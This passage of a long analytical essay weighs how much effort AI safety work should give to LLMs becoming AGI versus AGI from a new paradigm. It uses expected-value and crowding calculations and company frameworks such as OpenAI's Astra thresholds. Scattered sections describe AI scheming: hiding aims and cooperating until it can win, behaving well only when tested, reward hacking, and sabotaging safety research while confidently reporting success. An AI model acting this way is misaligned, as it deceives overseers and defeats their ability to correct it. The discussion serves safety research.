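Some critics reject the calculation because they don't believe anyone can put a meaningful number on *p*. One forum discussion compared forecasting AGI with forecasting an election. An election forecaster can list the possible turnouts and vote splits, give each combination a probability, and add up the probabilities of the combinations in which a given candidate wins. Nobody has a comparable list for AGI, so it's unclear what the probabilities would apply to.

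Byrnes's critic in the 2024 exchange took a similar position. The alien allegory depends heavily on the assumption that the aliens will come sooner or later. Byrnes considers this well over 90% likely, but the critic rejected the assumption. When another participant asked the critic whether he thought there was less than a 10% chance of AGI within 50 years, he said his uncertainty was "Knightian", meaning that he couldn't express it as odds. Most of the arguments he had seen either deferred to other people's guesses or extended straight lines on graphs.

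He also complained that the answer depended heavily on what AGI meant. The other participant suggested a more definite event, the ability to fairly easily build something as ambitious as a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy). That would make the question clearer, but it wouldn't give someone who distrusts probabilities a new reason to trust them.

The allegory also supports less than it might seem to, because it is about preparing for AGI *after* LLMs have failed to become it. A better version for the scaling scenario would stop earlier, while the astronomers are still arguing about the approaching dots that stand for LLMs. Some are confident that the dots are meteors, and others think they are ships. An astronomer who thinks they are probably meteors could still want some of the defences pointed at them.

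Funders who refuse to estimate *p* because they are deeply uncertain still have to decide whether to fund the work. They could ask how low *p* would have to be for the work to stop being worthwhile. Rearranging the condition gives a break-even value of *c* / (*d* × *L*). Suppose that the money could save 10,000 lives if spent on something else. If *d* is 1% and 8 billion lives are at stake, the break-even credence is about 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. Many people who can't say whether the scenario has a 2% or a 20% chance would still say it's more likely than that. If *d* is a hundred times smaller, however, the break-even credence rises to 1.25%, and they may be less sure that *p* exceeds it.

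Other people think deep uncertainty is a reason for calm. The economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, that nobody could foresee the consequences of the printing press or fossil fuels at the start of their eras, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He regarded extinction as one distant possibility among many and thought that society should "take the plunge". Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which defines the fallacy as concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, he argued, nobody would be reassured by having no idea what was going to happen.

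Alexander considered two possible better versions of Cowen's argument and objected to both. One is that we should start by assuming new inventions don't kill everyone, because about a hundred major inventions haven't. Alexander answers that a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one roughly a dozen times, and each time the new species wiped out its predecessor. The comparison with inventions suggests a risk near 0%, the comparison with species suggests a risk near 100%, and choosing between them is as hard as the original question. The other version is that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. By that reasoning, people could make any danger seem unlikely by listing additional harmless outcomes.

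Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has a similar weakness. He would give a statement a probability of 50% if he were completely uncertain about it, but the same ignorance can lead to different probabilities depending on how someone words the statement. The scaling scenario doesn't require a rule for total ignorance, because there is a good deal of evidence about LLMs, even if people interpret it differently.

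Uncertainty doesn't show that disaster is likely, either. A reader on the forum LessWrong observed that if people really were radically uncertain about the safety of AI, optimists would become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Likewise, admitting how little anyone knows about LLMs should lead a sceptic who is almost sure they will fall short to raise *p*, and someone who is almost sure they will become AGI to lower it.

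### Would the same argument justify preparing for anything?

If a small chance of an enormous loss is enough to justify preparing for it, then it seems we should also prepare for every other catastrophe that anyone can describe. A commenter on Alexander's blog made this point with a joke about the Vogons, the alien bureaucrats in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The commenter suggested that a Vogon fleet might be on its way to demolish the Earth and that advanced AI might be humanity's only hope of survival. Since there's no evidence that this is false, the commenter asked whether people who want to slow AI down are willing to take that chance.

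The joke leaves out *p* and *d*, which must both be large enough to justify preparing. There is no reason to think the Vogons are more likely than any of the countless other threats one could invent, and nobody has proposed a defence that would work against them.

In the forum exchange about the 1% threshold, one participant proposed a test for deciding which probabilities to take seriously. If several of the world's largest or most innovative companies are trying to build a technology, and a Nobel-winning scientist in the field thinks they might succeed, people should take the possibility seriously. If nobody serious is working on it, they can be much more sceptical. The AI researcher in the exchange answered that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate how close AGI is, and that many of the investors he had met didn't understand the technology. That is a good reason not to adopt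 the companies' estimates. But the test only has to distinguish the scaling scenario from far-fetched ones like the Vogons, and it can do that even if the companies are badly wrong about when AGI will arrive.

Another objection is that preparation uses up more than money. The writer Cory Doctorow, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), doubts that current statistical techniques will ever lead to intelligence, and calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". In terms of the formula, he thinks that *p* is tiny and that *c* includes attention diverted from other problems. The point about attention is fair whatever one thinks of LLMs. A budget for safety research leaves out what the researchers, and the politicians who listen to them, could otherwise have done with their time. How much is lost depends on the alternatives, including other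 kinds of AI safety work.

### Why not wait until the doubt is settled?

Even a sceptic who accepts all this might prefer to wait. If LLMs stall, nobody will need the preparations, and if they don't, there may still be time to start. Someone who waits pays the cost only if the scenario proves real, which on average saves (1 − *p*) × *c*. But work that starts late may lower the chance of disaster by a smaller amount, *d*′. Preparing now is better when

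*p* × (*d* − *d*′) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If a late start were just as effective, waiting would always be right. If a late start halved the benefit in the earlier example, from 1% to 0.5%, waiting would lead to 2 million more deaths on average and save 95% of the money. So the decision depends largely on how long the preparations take and how much warning people will get.

Byrnes discussed this in a reply to Dileep George, a researcher in AI and neuroscience who joined DeepMind in 2022. George also doubts LLMs, and compares them to the airships of the early 1900s, which were far ahead of the Wright brothers' aeroplanes until the aeroplanes overtook them. In a podcast interview, he suggested AI would develop gradually, so people would notice problems and adapt as they came up. Byrnes answered that gradual progress can still be much too fast, and that people may not use whatever time they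 have.

His first reason was that hardly anyone pays attention to an algorithm until it works very well. George believes he is laying the foundations of AGI, yet only a tiny fraction of AI researchers follow his papers. This is partly why Byrnes expects so little warning, perhaps none. Companies would already have the chips, software and engineers to scale the algorithm up.

Byrnes also doubted that small problems would give fair warning of large ones. People planning a coup usually wait until they expect to win, rather than starting with a feeble attempt and gradually improving on it. An AI that wanted power could likewise cooperate for as long as cooperation served it, so the danger could grow without any visible increase in trouble. Even when a problem is obvious, governments can waste the time they have. Byrnes gave the example of the US government preventing scientists from testing people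 for Covid-19 at the beginning of the pandemic.

His last reason was that the research may be slow. The straightforward ways of giving an AI safe motives seem to require it to behave well on inputs an adversary chose to mislead it, and machine learning researchers have failed to solve that problem for many years. Some other approaches might need a complete map of the connections in a human brain, which he thought was probably decades away. He has made a similar point about climate change, where the situation would be worse today if people hadn't invested in renewable energy research more than 30 years ago.

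Byrnes was writing about brain-like AGI, and his reasons don't all apply equally to LLMs. His point about attention hardly applies, since LLMs are among the most closely watched technologies in the world. The Hugging Face breach also fits George's picture better than Byrnes's, because the agents caused a visible problem well short of a catastrophe. But a model that hid its aims would produce no such warning, and the slow research would take just as long. Waiting is therefore still not easy to defend for the scaling scenario, but it is easier to defend there than for the new-paradigm scenario.

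The doubt may also be impossible to settle in advance. The reader who imagined a clunky LLM developing a better kind of AI thought that people would have to train one, using about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, to find out whether it could. If that is right and the LLM succeeds, anyone waiting for the answer would learn it only when the dangerous system arrived. If the LLM fails, the next candidate might soon follow, as Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*.

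### Thresholds written in advance

AI companies have tried planning ahead, using thresholds like those in DeepMind's strategy. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework covers areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

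In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking in its coming model, Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level. Less than four weeks passed between the announcement and the confirmation, which would have been very little time to start thinking about what such a model required.

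In response to the finding, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release, and held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. It trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated* reported. At first, only a group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistake users' legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber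 tools* (2026) reported.

A sceptic could have been right in 2023 that LLMs would never run a company and still have been wrong to call this planning pointless, because the threshold was for a specific dangerous ability, not AGI. The episode is also some evidence that a company will accept real costs when a model crosses a threshold the company set earlier.

It is weaker evidence that the line caused the company to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the preliminary finding about Astra and the Hugging Face breach as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. The breach might have led to much the same delay without any framework. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as Astra approached the threshold, and the company itself judged whether Astra had reached the Critical level and whether the safeguards were good enough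 for release.

Anthropic's experience is more discouraging. In February 2026, it released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company can still choose to pause, but it no longer promises to do so when competition is close and stopping is expensive, which is when a pledge is most useful.

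This affects the estimate of *d*, since preparation does no good if the developer of the dangerous model doesn't use it. A sceptic deciding whether the work is worthwhile should allow for the chance that a company abandons its plans under pressure. That chance is probably higher for promises to stop than for technical work. A company can withdraw a pledge, but a better way to monitor models would still be available after the policy changed, including to other companies.

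## How much effort should go to a scenario one doubts?

The harm that could come from wrongly dismissing the scaling scenario is a good reason to prepare for it rather than do nothing. But a safety researcher who stopped preparing for it would usually prepare for another catastrophe instead, such as the new-paradigm scenario, which could do about as much harm.

In the earlier example, a sceptic gave the scaling scenario a 5% chance, and $10 billion of preparation saved 4 million lives on average. If the sceptic gives the new-paradigm scenario a 50% chance and thinks the same money would be just as effective there, it would save 40 million lives on average. The 8 billion lives at stake appear in both calculations, so they can't affect which use of the money is better. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses this cancelling to avoid the hard question of how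 to weigh a lower risk of extinction against more ordinary goods. He compares only different ways of lowering the risk, so all the benefits are in the same units.

High stakes can be a reason to work on AI safety instead of buying malaria bednets, but they don't help a safety researcher choose which scenario to work on. That choice depends on how likely each scenario is, how much work other people will do on it, and how much a given amount of work can achieve.

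The stakes aren't exactly equal across scenarios. Some catastrophes caused by models short of AGI would kill far fewer people than a hostile superintelligence. Byrnes also thinks AGI from a new paradigm would be more likely than an LLM to turn on people, which leaves more risk to remove. But a year of work wouldn't necessarily remove more of it, because nearly certain outcomes are usually harder to change than ones that could go either way. Extra work may therefore achieve little in a very dangerous scenario.

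### Crowding

In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty nobody knows. If a safety problem is equally likely to take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years to solve, going from 10 researcher-years to 100 raises the chance of success by as much as going from 100 to 1,000, which takes ten times as much extra work. The chance of success then grows with the logarithm of the effort, so after ten times as much effort, an extra researcher-year adds only a tenth as much to that chance. Cotton-Barratt argues that the same pattern holds for whole fields made up of many unrelated problems, and cites data on drug approvals among his evidence.

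Let *p* be the credence in a scenario, *L* the stakes, and *x* the effort that goes into preparing for it. The marginal value, meaning the good that one more unit of effort does, is then proportional to

*p* × *L* / *x*.

If one more unit of effort would do more good on one scenario than on the other, some effort should shift to that scenario. The best split therefore makes the marginal values equal, which happens when the effort on each scenario is proportional to *p* × *L*. If the stakes are equal, a sceptic who gives the scaling scenario a 10% chance should want it to get about 10% of the effort.

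The formula leaves out a constant that depends on how widely the problem's difficulty might range. Cotton-Barratt thinks this omission rarely matters much. If one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and another's only three, their constants would differ by a factor of two.

Suppose the sceptic gives the scaling scenario a 10% probability and the new-paradigm scenario 90%, with equal stakes. Based on Byrnes's rough impression of the field, 95 of every 100 units of effort go to the scaling scenario and 5 to the new-paradigm scenario. One more unit is worth 0.9/5, or 0.18, on the new-paradigm scenario and 0.1/95, or about 0.00105, on the scaling scenario, so it is worth about 171 times as much on the new-paradigm scenario.

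This ratio is the product of 9, from the sceptic's odds, and 19, from the crowding. So the crowding contributes more than the scepticism, and someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would still get a ratio of 19. The ratio also depends heavily on a split that nobody has measured carefully. If the real split were 80 to 20, the sceptic's ratio would fall to 36.

This calculation assumes that work on LLMs is useless if AGI comes from a different kind of algorithm. Suppose instead that a fifth of it would transfer. The 95 units on LLMs then contribute 19 units to the new-paradigm scenario, bringing its total to 24. One more unit aimed directly at that scenario is worth 0.9/24, or 0.0375. One more unit on LLMs is worth about 0.0086, which is the same 0.00105 as before from the scaling scenario plus a fifth of 0.0375. The direct unit is now worth about 4.4 times as much as the LLM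 unit, down from 171 times.

The ratio falls so far because a unit of LLM work is now always worth at least a fifth of a unit aimed at the new paradigm. This caps the ratio at 5, however crowded LLM safety becomes. Almost nine-tenths of the value the sceptic sees in another unit of LLM work now comes from the new-paradigm scenario, which the work wasn't meant for. The best share for LLM work rises only slightly, from 10% to 12.5%.

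### How much better would LLM work have to be?

The illustration also assumes that, apart from crowding, a unit of work does equal good in both scenarios. Suppose instead that the stakes or the leverage (how much difference a unit of work makes if the scenario happens) are *k* times higher in the scaling scenario. Without transfer, an extra unit of work is then worth the same in both when the odds in favour of the scaling scenario are 19/*k* to 1.

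| Advantage of the scaling scenario (*k*) | Break-even odds | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 19 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 171 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

People whose credence in the scaling scenario is above the break-even value should want the next unit of effort to go to it. If stakes and leverage are equal, the break-even value is 95%, or 76% if a fifth of the work transfers. So many people who expect LLMs to become AGI should still want some of the field to move. Greenblatt's estimate of 65%, which assumed that AGI arrives before 2035, is roughly the break-even credence at a *k* of 10 without transfer.

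One can easily overestimate *k* by counting crowding twice. In 2016, one alignment researcher guessed that an hour of work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. The researcher reasoned that less work would be done in the shorter time, so returns would have diminished less. The formula already includes the amount of work on each scenario as *x*, so using this guess as *k* would count the same effect again.

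### What depends on the logarithm

Returns don't have to be logarithmic. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a field with a few excellent opportunities and many poor ones, following a power law. If people take the best opportunities first, then after *x* units have been spent, the value of one more is proportional to 1/*x*^η, where η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1. The funder Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 in 2021 for money going to the charity evaluator GiveWell, though it treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default.

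Without transfer, the sceptic's ratio becomes 9 × 19^η. When η is 0.375, the ratio is about 27 instead of 171, and if the scenarios have equal stakes and leverage, the break-even credence falls from 95% to about 75%. The next unit of effort should still go to the new-paradigm scenario, as it would for any positive η.

The best split is more sensitive to η. Effort should be proportional to credence only if returns are logarithmic. If returns diminish slowly, it makes sense to put nearly all the effort into the more likely scenario. The scaling scenario would get less than 1% of the effort if η were 0.375, and 25% if η were 2. Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that he still preferred his own assumption for the difficulty of finding important research breakthroughs. He thought a power law might fit opportunities to fund research, since a funder can probably find plenty of mediocre research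 to pay for.

The formula also becomes unreliable when very little work has been done. As *x* approaches zero, the logarithmic version makes the first unit of work infinitely valuable. But a research programme may need several people before it produces anything, so returns could increase at first. Work on new paradigms may still be at that stage. If so, one newcomer would be worth less than the formula suggests, and a group of ten might be worth more than ten separate newcomers.

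### Urgency

In Cotton-Barratt's model, *x* is all the work people will have done by the time they need the answer, including work that hasn't started yet. This matters because the scaling scenario is probably more urgent. Developers already have LLMs, but someone still has to discover the new paradigm. Only people working now or soon can prepare for an early AGI, while many others will have time to prepare for a late one.

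A post on the Effective Altruism Forum gives an example with 500 researchers, in which AGI is equally likely to arrive in exactly 10 years or exactly 20. If they all spend the first decade preparing for the early date and it passes without AGI, they can spend the second decade preparing for the late one, so each date gets 5,000 researcher-years. If they split the first decade equally between the two dates, the early date gets 2,500 and the late date 7,500. Giving both dates equal effort therefore requires everyone to work on the early date first.

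The same reasoning greatly changes the sceptic's calculation. Suppose AGI from LLMs would arrive in 5 years and AGI from a new paradigm in 15, and the field does 100 units of work a year. If LLMs haven't become AGI after 5 years, everyone moves to the new paradigm and does another 1,000 units of work there. The best plan is then to devote 150 of the first 500 units, or 30%, to the scaling scenario, even though the sceptic considers it only 10% likely. If the field instead keeps its split of 95 to 5 in favour of scaling for those 5 years, an extra unit on the new paradigm is worth only about 4 times as much as one on scaling, even if no LLM work transfers to the new paradigm. If a fifth of it does, the ratio is a little over 2.

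A sceptic who accepts these dates has a good reason to support more LLM work than the odds alone would justify. But the calculation assumes that researchers will move to the new paradigm in time. Byrnes expects little or no warning and thinks the paradigm could arrive within 5 years. If it did, nobody would have moved, and the ratio without transfer would be 171 again. Researchers might also be slow to give up on LLMs, because these could keep improving at many things without ever becoming AGI.

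In 2015, Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at his institute for rough estimates comparing early AI, arriving within two decades, with late AI, arriving in the five decades after that. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that late AI would eventually receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though early AI was much less likely.

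The individual estimates varied widely, so using the lowest answer to each question gives about 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also considered what would happen if work attracted more work, so that a 1% increase today remained a 1% increase until the deadline. Only the amount of past work would then matter, and the median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two calculations and weakly favoured more work on early AI.

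Cotton-Barratt's argument for the urgent scenario relied on few people working on it. Byrnes once had a similar reason for thinking about LLMs, though early AI and AI from LLMs are not quite the same category. Just after GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-4, came out, he wrote some blog posts about what would happen if its successors became dangerous. He recalled in 2023 that he had no strong view about whether they would, but it seemed worth thinking about and "not many other people were doing so at the time". Since then, LLMs have become the main subject of AI safety research.

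Forethought revisited the question of urgency in January 2026, comparing scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argued that people trying to prevent an AI takeover should consider both how much they can reduce the risk and how good the future they save would be, which might vary between scenarios. Both authors estimated that the future would be most valuable in the 2035 scenario, about 30% to 50% more so than in the 2027 scenario, mainly because a sudden, early transition would make it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

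Forethought judged that experienced researchers who could start immediately might well achieve this. Funders probably couldn't, because they would have too little time to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. Forethought described the work as rough and said it could easily have ranked 2027 highest if it had made the estimates on another day. In any case, a factor of 1.5 makes little difference to the sceptic's choice when crowding alone contributes a factor of 19.

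Slower research can also be useful when time is short. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could give a capable AI an unfinished research programme to continue. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. If this is right, some work on new paradigms would remain useful even if LLMs became AGI first. But people would need an AI they could trust to do the research, and enough time to use it.

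### Existing systems and company money

LLM safety also has practical advantages. Researchers can test an idea on an existing model and find out within weeks whether it works. They also know which companies build the most advanced models, and many of them work for or with those companies. Forethought expects researchers' influence to weaken as governments become more involved or the leading projects move to China. Nobody knows who will build the first AGI from a new paradigm, so its developer might never hear of the safety research.

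These are reasons to think *k* is greater than 1, but LLM work would have to be 171 times as effective to cancel the sceptic's ratio of 171 without transfer. People who think it's impossible to study the safety of an undiscovered algorithm might accept even that figure. Byrnes would not, because scientists can already study the brain, but he would still have to show that studying it leads to usable safeguards. A sceptic who expects some other kind of algorithm has even less to study.

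On the other hand, AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for some of the safety work on LLMs. Customers want models that follow instructions, and a company doesn't want its own models breaking into other people's computers. For instance, OpenAI accepted delays and higher computing costs to make Astra safer. If a company would otherwise have hired someone else for the same job, the researcher who takes it adds only the difference between their work and that person's. No company is selling brain-like AGI, so fewer people who aren't worried about the long term will pay to make it safe.

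But companies have less reason to pay for research on problems that their customers will never notice, or for outsiders to investigate their mistakes. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for example, is work that a company can't credibly do on its own. So some parts of LLM safety may be much less crowded than the field as a whole, and a sceptic who wants fewer people in the field could still want more people doing independent investigations.

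### The next researcher

On these numbers, the best share of effort for the scaling scenario could be 10%, 12.5% or 30%, depending on the assumptions, but it is not zero. If everybody took a sceptic's advice to abandon LLM safety, the sceptic should want some of them to return to it. But a 95% share would be far above all of these, so a sceptic can be glad that some people work on LLM safety and still want the next researcher to do something else.

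The sceptic should recommend the new-paradigm scenario less strongly as more people move to work on it. Without transfer or any adjustment for urgency, the sceptic's ratio would fall from 171 to 9 if the two scenarios received equal effort, and to 1 if the scaling scenario received 10% of the effort.

The answer also depends on how productive a researcher would be on each scenario. The field needs to cover both, but each person can work on just one. Someone with ten years of experience in LLM safety might be five times as productive there as they would be after retraining in neuroscience. They should retrain if the ratio is 171 but stay if it is 4.4. A student who would be equally good at either should choose the new-paradigm scenario at either ratio.

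Funders can shift to new paradigms sooner than researchers because they don't have to retrain. But if only a few people know how to work on these paradigms, a large grant could go to weak projects or raise the salaries of people who would have done the work anyway. Funders might do more good at first by paying for students to learn the subject, though this would take years to help.

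## Would the work still be useful if AGI came from a different kind of system?

A sceptic has much less reason to move people out of LLM safety if some of their work would carry over to a new kind of AI. The earlier illustration assumed that a fifth of it would, which was enough to weaken the sceptic's case this much. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it probably differs a lot between kinds of research.

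A post on the Alignment Forum argues that much of the work on LLM alignment would still be useful if the first AI able to take over the world were a different kind of system. Its author was planning to work on LLM alignment, wanted to check that the plan made sense, and happily concludes in a footnote that it does. The author was therefore not a neutral judge, but the post goes through the research in detail and lists its own exceptions.

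The author distinguishes two ways the work could help. In *direct transfer*, researchers apply the same methods to the new system. In *indirect transfer*, well-behaved LLMs help people build and supervise it.

The post assumes that the new system is at least as capable as current LLMs but not wildly superhuman, and that people can train it to do specific things. The first assumption matters a great deal because, if the new system became superintelligent as quickly as Byrnes expects, researchers might have only months to try their methods on it.

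### Reusing the methods

Behavioural tests would be the easiest to reuse, because a tester gives the system a task and looks at what it does, without needing to know how it works. Tests for dangerous abilities, or for whether a system only pretends to share its developers' goals, would run on another kind of AI without changes. So would much of the testing software researchers have built, such as Petri, an AI agent that automatically probes other models for bad behaviour.

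The author also expects a decent amount of interpretability work to transfer, though it looks much more closely tied to LLMs because it studies what happens inside them. Many interpretability methods split a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers then work out what a component represents from the situations in which it becomes active. A general AI of any design would have far more knowledge than it needed for a single task, so most of its components could stay inactive most of the time. A handful of active components would also be easier for people to follow than thousands.

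The author's other reason is more speculative. According to the natural representation hypothesis, different AIs that learn about the same world represent it in similar ways. If that is true, researchers could translate an unfamiliar component into an LLM's terms and then use their existing tools. Researchers have already translated between different models' embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its inputs) without any matched examples. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a system that had learned mainly by acting in the world.

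Researchers could also repeat their experiments on a different kind of AI. They often deliberately train a model to misbehave and then study it. In one experiment, they gave a model a hidden objective and had teams try to discover what it was. In another, they let a model learn to cheat in its training environments and looked at how else its behaviour changed. The author thinks that most recent LLM alignment studies could be repeated this way, as long as researchers had some way to train the new system, and that AI coding assistants might do most of the work. The results could be completely different, but researchers wouldn't have to design the experiments again.

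A commenter who had worked on such a safety plan agreed that many of these methods assume only that the system learns, not that it is an LLM.

### Where the methods might fail

Research on visible reasoning is the author's clearest exception. Today's LLMs usually write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers can check it for signs of deception. A system that did all its thinking internally would leave no chain of thought to check. Some of the broader techniques might still have equivalents, but most of this work would no longer be useful.

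Hobbhahn put readable reasoning at the top of his priorities for an early AGI and ranked fundamental interpretability much lower. Someone choosing projects that would transfer to a different kind of system would roughly reverse that order. This is a problem for anyone who wants LLM safety work to also help if AGI comes from a new paradigm.

Losing the visible reasoning might not make a system's internals harder to understand. One researcher who studies recurrent networks, which carry an internal state forward from step to step, said they were fairly easy to interpret, probably easier than LLMs. He added that he was probably biased, because hardly anyone else in alignment was working on them.

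The author's other main exception is that a different kind of AI might *generalise* differently, meaning that the same training could lead it to behave differently in new situations. A personality test that reliably detects flattery in LLMs might predict nothing about another system. Misbehaviour that researchers train into the new system might not resemble misbehaviour that arises on its own. The system might also be better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. The author finds it hard to say in advance how likely these failures are.

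Differences in how systems generalise could affect far more of the research than the loss of visible reasoning would, because they could make a test worthless even if researchers can still run it. Tests of ability are less vulnerable than tests of character. If a system breaks into a well-protected network during a test, it has that ability, whatever its design. But a system that gives kind answers might be kind, or it might have learned that seeming kind gets it what it wants. Much of the disagreement about transfer concerns tests of character.

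### Help from aligned LLMs

Indirect transfer doesn't require the two kinds of AI to resemble each other. If LLMs do much of the work of designing their successor, people will need to trust them. An LLM with goals of its own might sabotage the safety research, or give the new system goals that suited the LLM better than they suited its developers. LLMs that people could trust would also make better monitors for the new system.

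An honest LLM could still do harm by being careless. Nobody can easily check whether a new system is safe, so an LLM might do a mediocre job of aligning it and confidently report success. The author therefore wants research on getting models to try their best at tasks whose results are hard to verify.

The work's value to a sceptic depends on what they expect of LLMs. Someone who thinks LLMs will fall just short of AGI and then invent the system that replaces them should value it highly. Byrnes expects LLMs to remain useful tools, and in *Foom & Doom 2*, the sequel to his June 2025 essay, he doubts that they are competent enough to help much with supervising the AI that comes after them.

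He also doubts that a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one that keeps learning. Suppose the stronger AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. All its decisions now depend on what it learned in that time. A supervisor can't judge any of them in isolation, so checking a small sample would be almost as hard as redoing the whole project. A supervisor that learned everything it needed would have taken in the same new ideas and might have changed in the same dangerous ways. These objections would also apply to DeepMind's plan to have models help people judge other models' output.

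### Do LLMs tell us anything about AGI?

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (December 2023), independent alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis disputed the idea that findings about current AIs carry over to AGI. Some researchers had become more optimistic because LLMs showed no sign of secretly plotting against people. Ruthenis agreed that they weren't plotting, but the classic worries about AGI concern systems that can plan like people, hide their intentions and pursue their own goals. If LLMs can't do this, he argued, they aren't the systems that the worries are about, and they probably won't become AGI.

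He compared learning about AGI from LLMs to studying a gorilla's brain to win a debate on moral philosophy. The gorilla lacks the very thing one would need to understand. He also thought that LLMs are safe because of what limits them, so a developer who removed the limit would remove the safety too. He particularly feared that a researcher would correctly conclude that LLMs are safe, later make a small design change that lets the system plan, and never reconsider the earlier conclusion.

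One commenter thought the title was overstated. He agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about more powerful systems, but he expected researchers to get significant data from careful experiments, such as deliberately training models to misbehave. He also thought it about 15% likely that AI could automate research while being unable to scheme seriously except in its written reasoning. In that case, reading the reasoning would catch most of the deception people worry about, and it would be a mistake to neglect such work just because it might not transfer. Another commenter thought the probability was much higher than 15%.

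Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate and that he might have been tempted by clickbait, but he mostly stood by it. He narrowed his main point to say that the processes inside today's AIs may not include everything important that would happen inside an AGI, so it is risky to assume that an AGI would share their limitations.

Even if that narrower claim is true, much of the work could still transfer directly. Ruthenis warns against carrying over findings, such as that models don't scheme, while the Alignment Forum post mostly proposes carrying over methods that researchers can use to test whether a new system schemes.

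Ruthenis's picture of LLMs is also out of date. He expected that developers could make LLMs a thousand times larger without the models gaining goals of their own, if the training stayed the same. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. The Hugging Face breach, by agents built on models trained this way, makes current systems more relevant to his worry than the chatbots of 2023 were, though it isn't the world-ending plot he had in mind.

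People can also be too optimistic that alignment work will transfer to other kinds of AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that measures against reward hacking, where a model cheats on a task to get rewarded, also reduced deception and sabotage. An OpenAI employee wrote that everyone should become much more confident that alignment is solvable. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) welcomes the result but is less optimistic about what it implies for AI in general. The experiment was on LLMs, and someone would have to repeat it on another kind of AI to know whether that kind behaves the same way.

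A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum went further than Ruthenis and saw little value in any safety research that assumes LLMs will become AGI. The critic argued by analogy that someone who expected air travel to depend on airships might have spent years studying hydrogen and helium to make it safe, and none of that work would have helped with aeroplanes.

Whether airship research would have stayed useful depends largely on its subject. Work on weather forecasting or engine reliability would have helped the first airlines. The airship comparison is a good argument against research on peculiarities of LLMs, such as their written reasoning, but a much weaker one against tests of whether a system can hack into a bank.

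In a similar discussion on the same forum, someone who accepted that LLMs might not become AGI gave a different reply. They wrote that a completely new paradigm might invalidate many of the most concrete safety techniques, but that this would make the situation "worse, not better". That is a good answer to anyone who thinks doubt about LLMs makes AI less dangerous, but it doesn't defend the research. If a new paradigm would leave people with few working techniques, that seems to be a reason to start preparing for it now, as Byrnes advises.

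### Where good behaviour comes from

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why he expects research on LLMs to be misleading about AGI. He accepts that LLMs seem basically nice, but he thinks this is real evidence about them only because of how they learn. An LLM trained on what people wrote in some situation tends to write the same sort of thing. People who are kind to each other in a text usually aren't preparing to betray each other, so a model that copies them usually isn't preparing to betray anyone either.

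People don't learn to act this way. If you see Ahmed waiting in a queue and then buying ice cream, you learn how to get ice cream, but you won't join the queue unless you want some. A brain-like AGI would learn about people in the same way. It would know what kindness looks like and when it is useful, but that knowledge wouldn't make it want to be kind. Its desires would come from its reward function, the part of the program that scores what it does. Most people have social instincts that make them care about others, and Byrnes thinks this misleads them into expecting any intelligent being to care.

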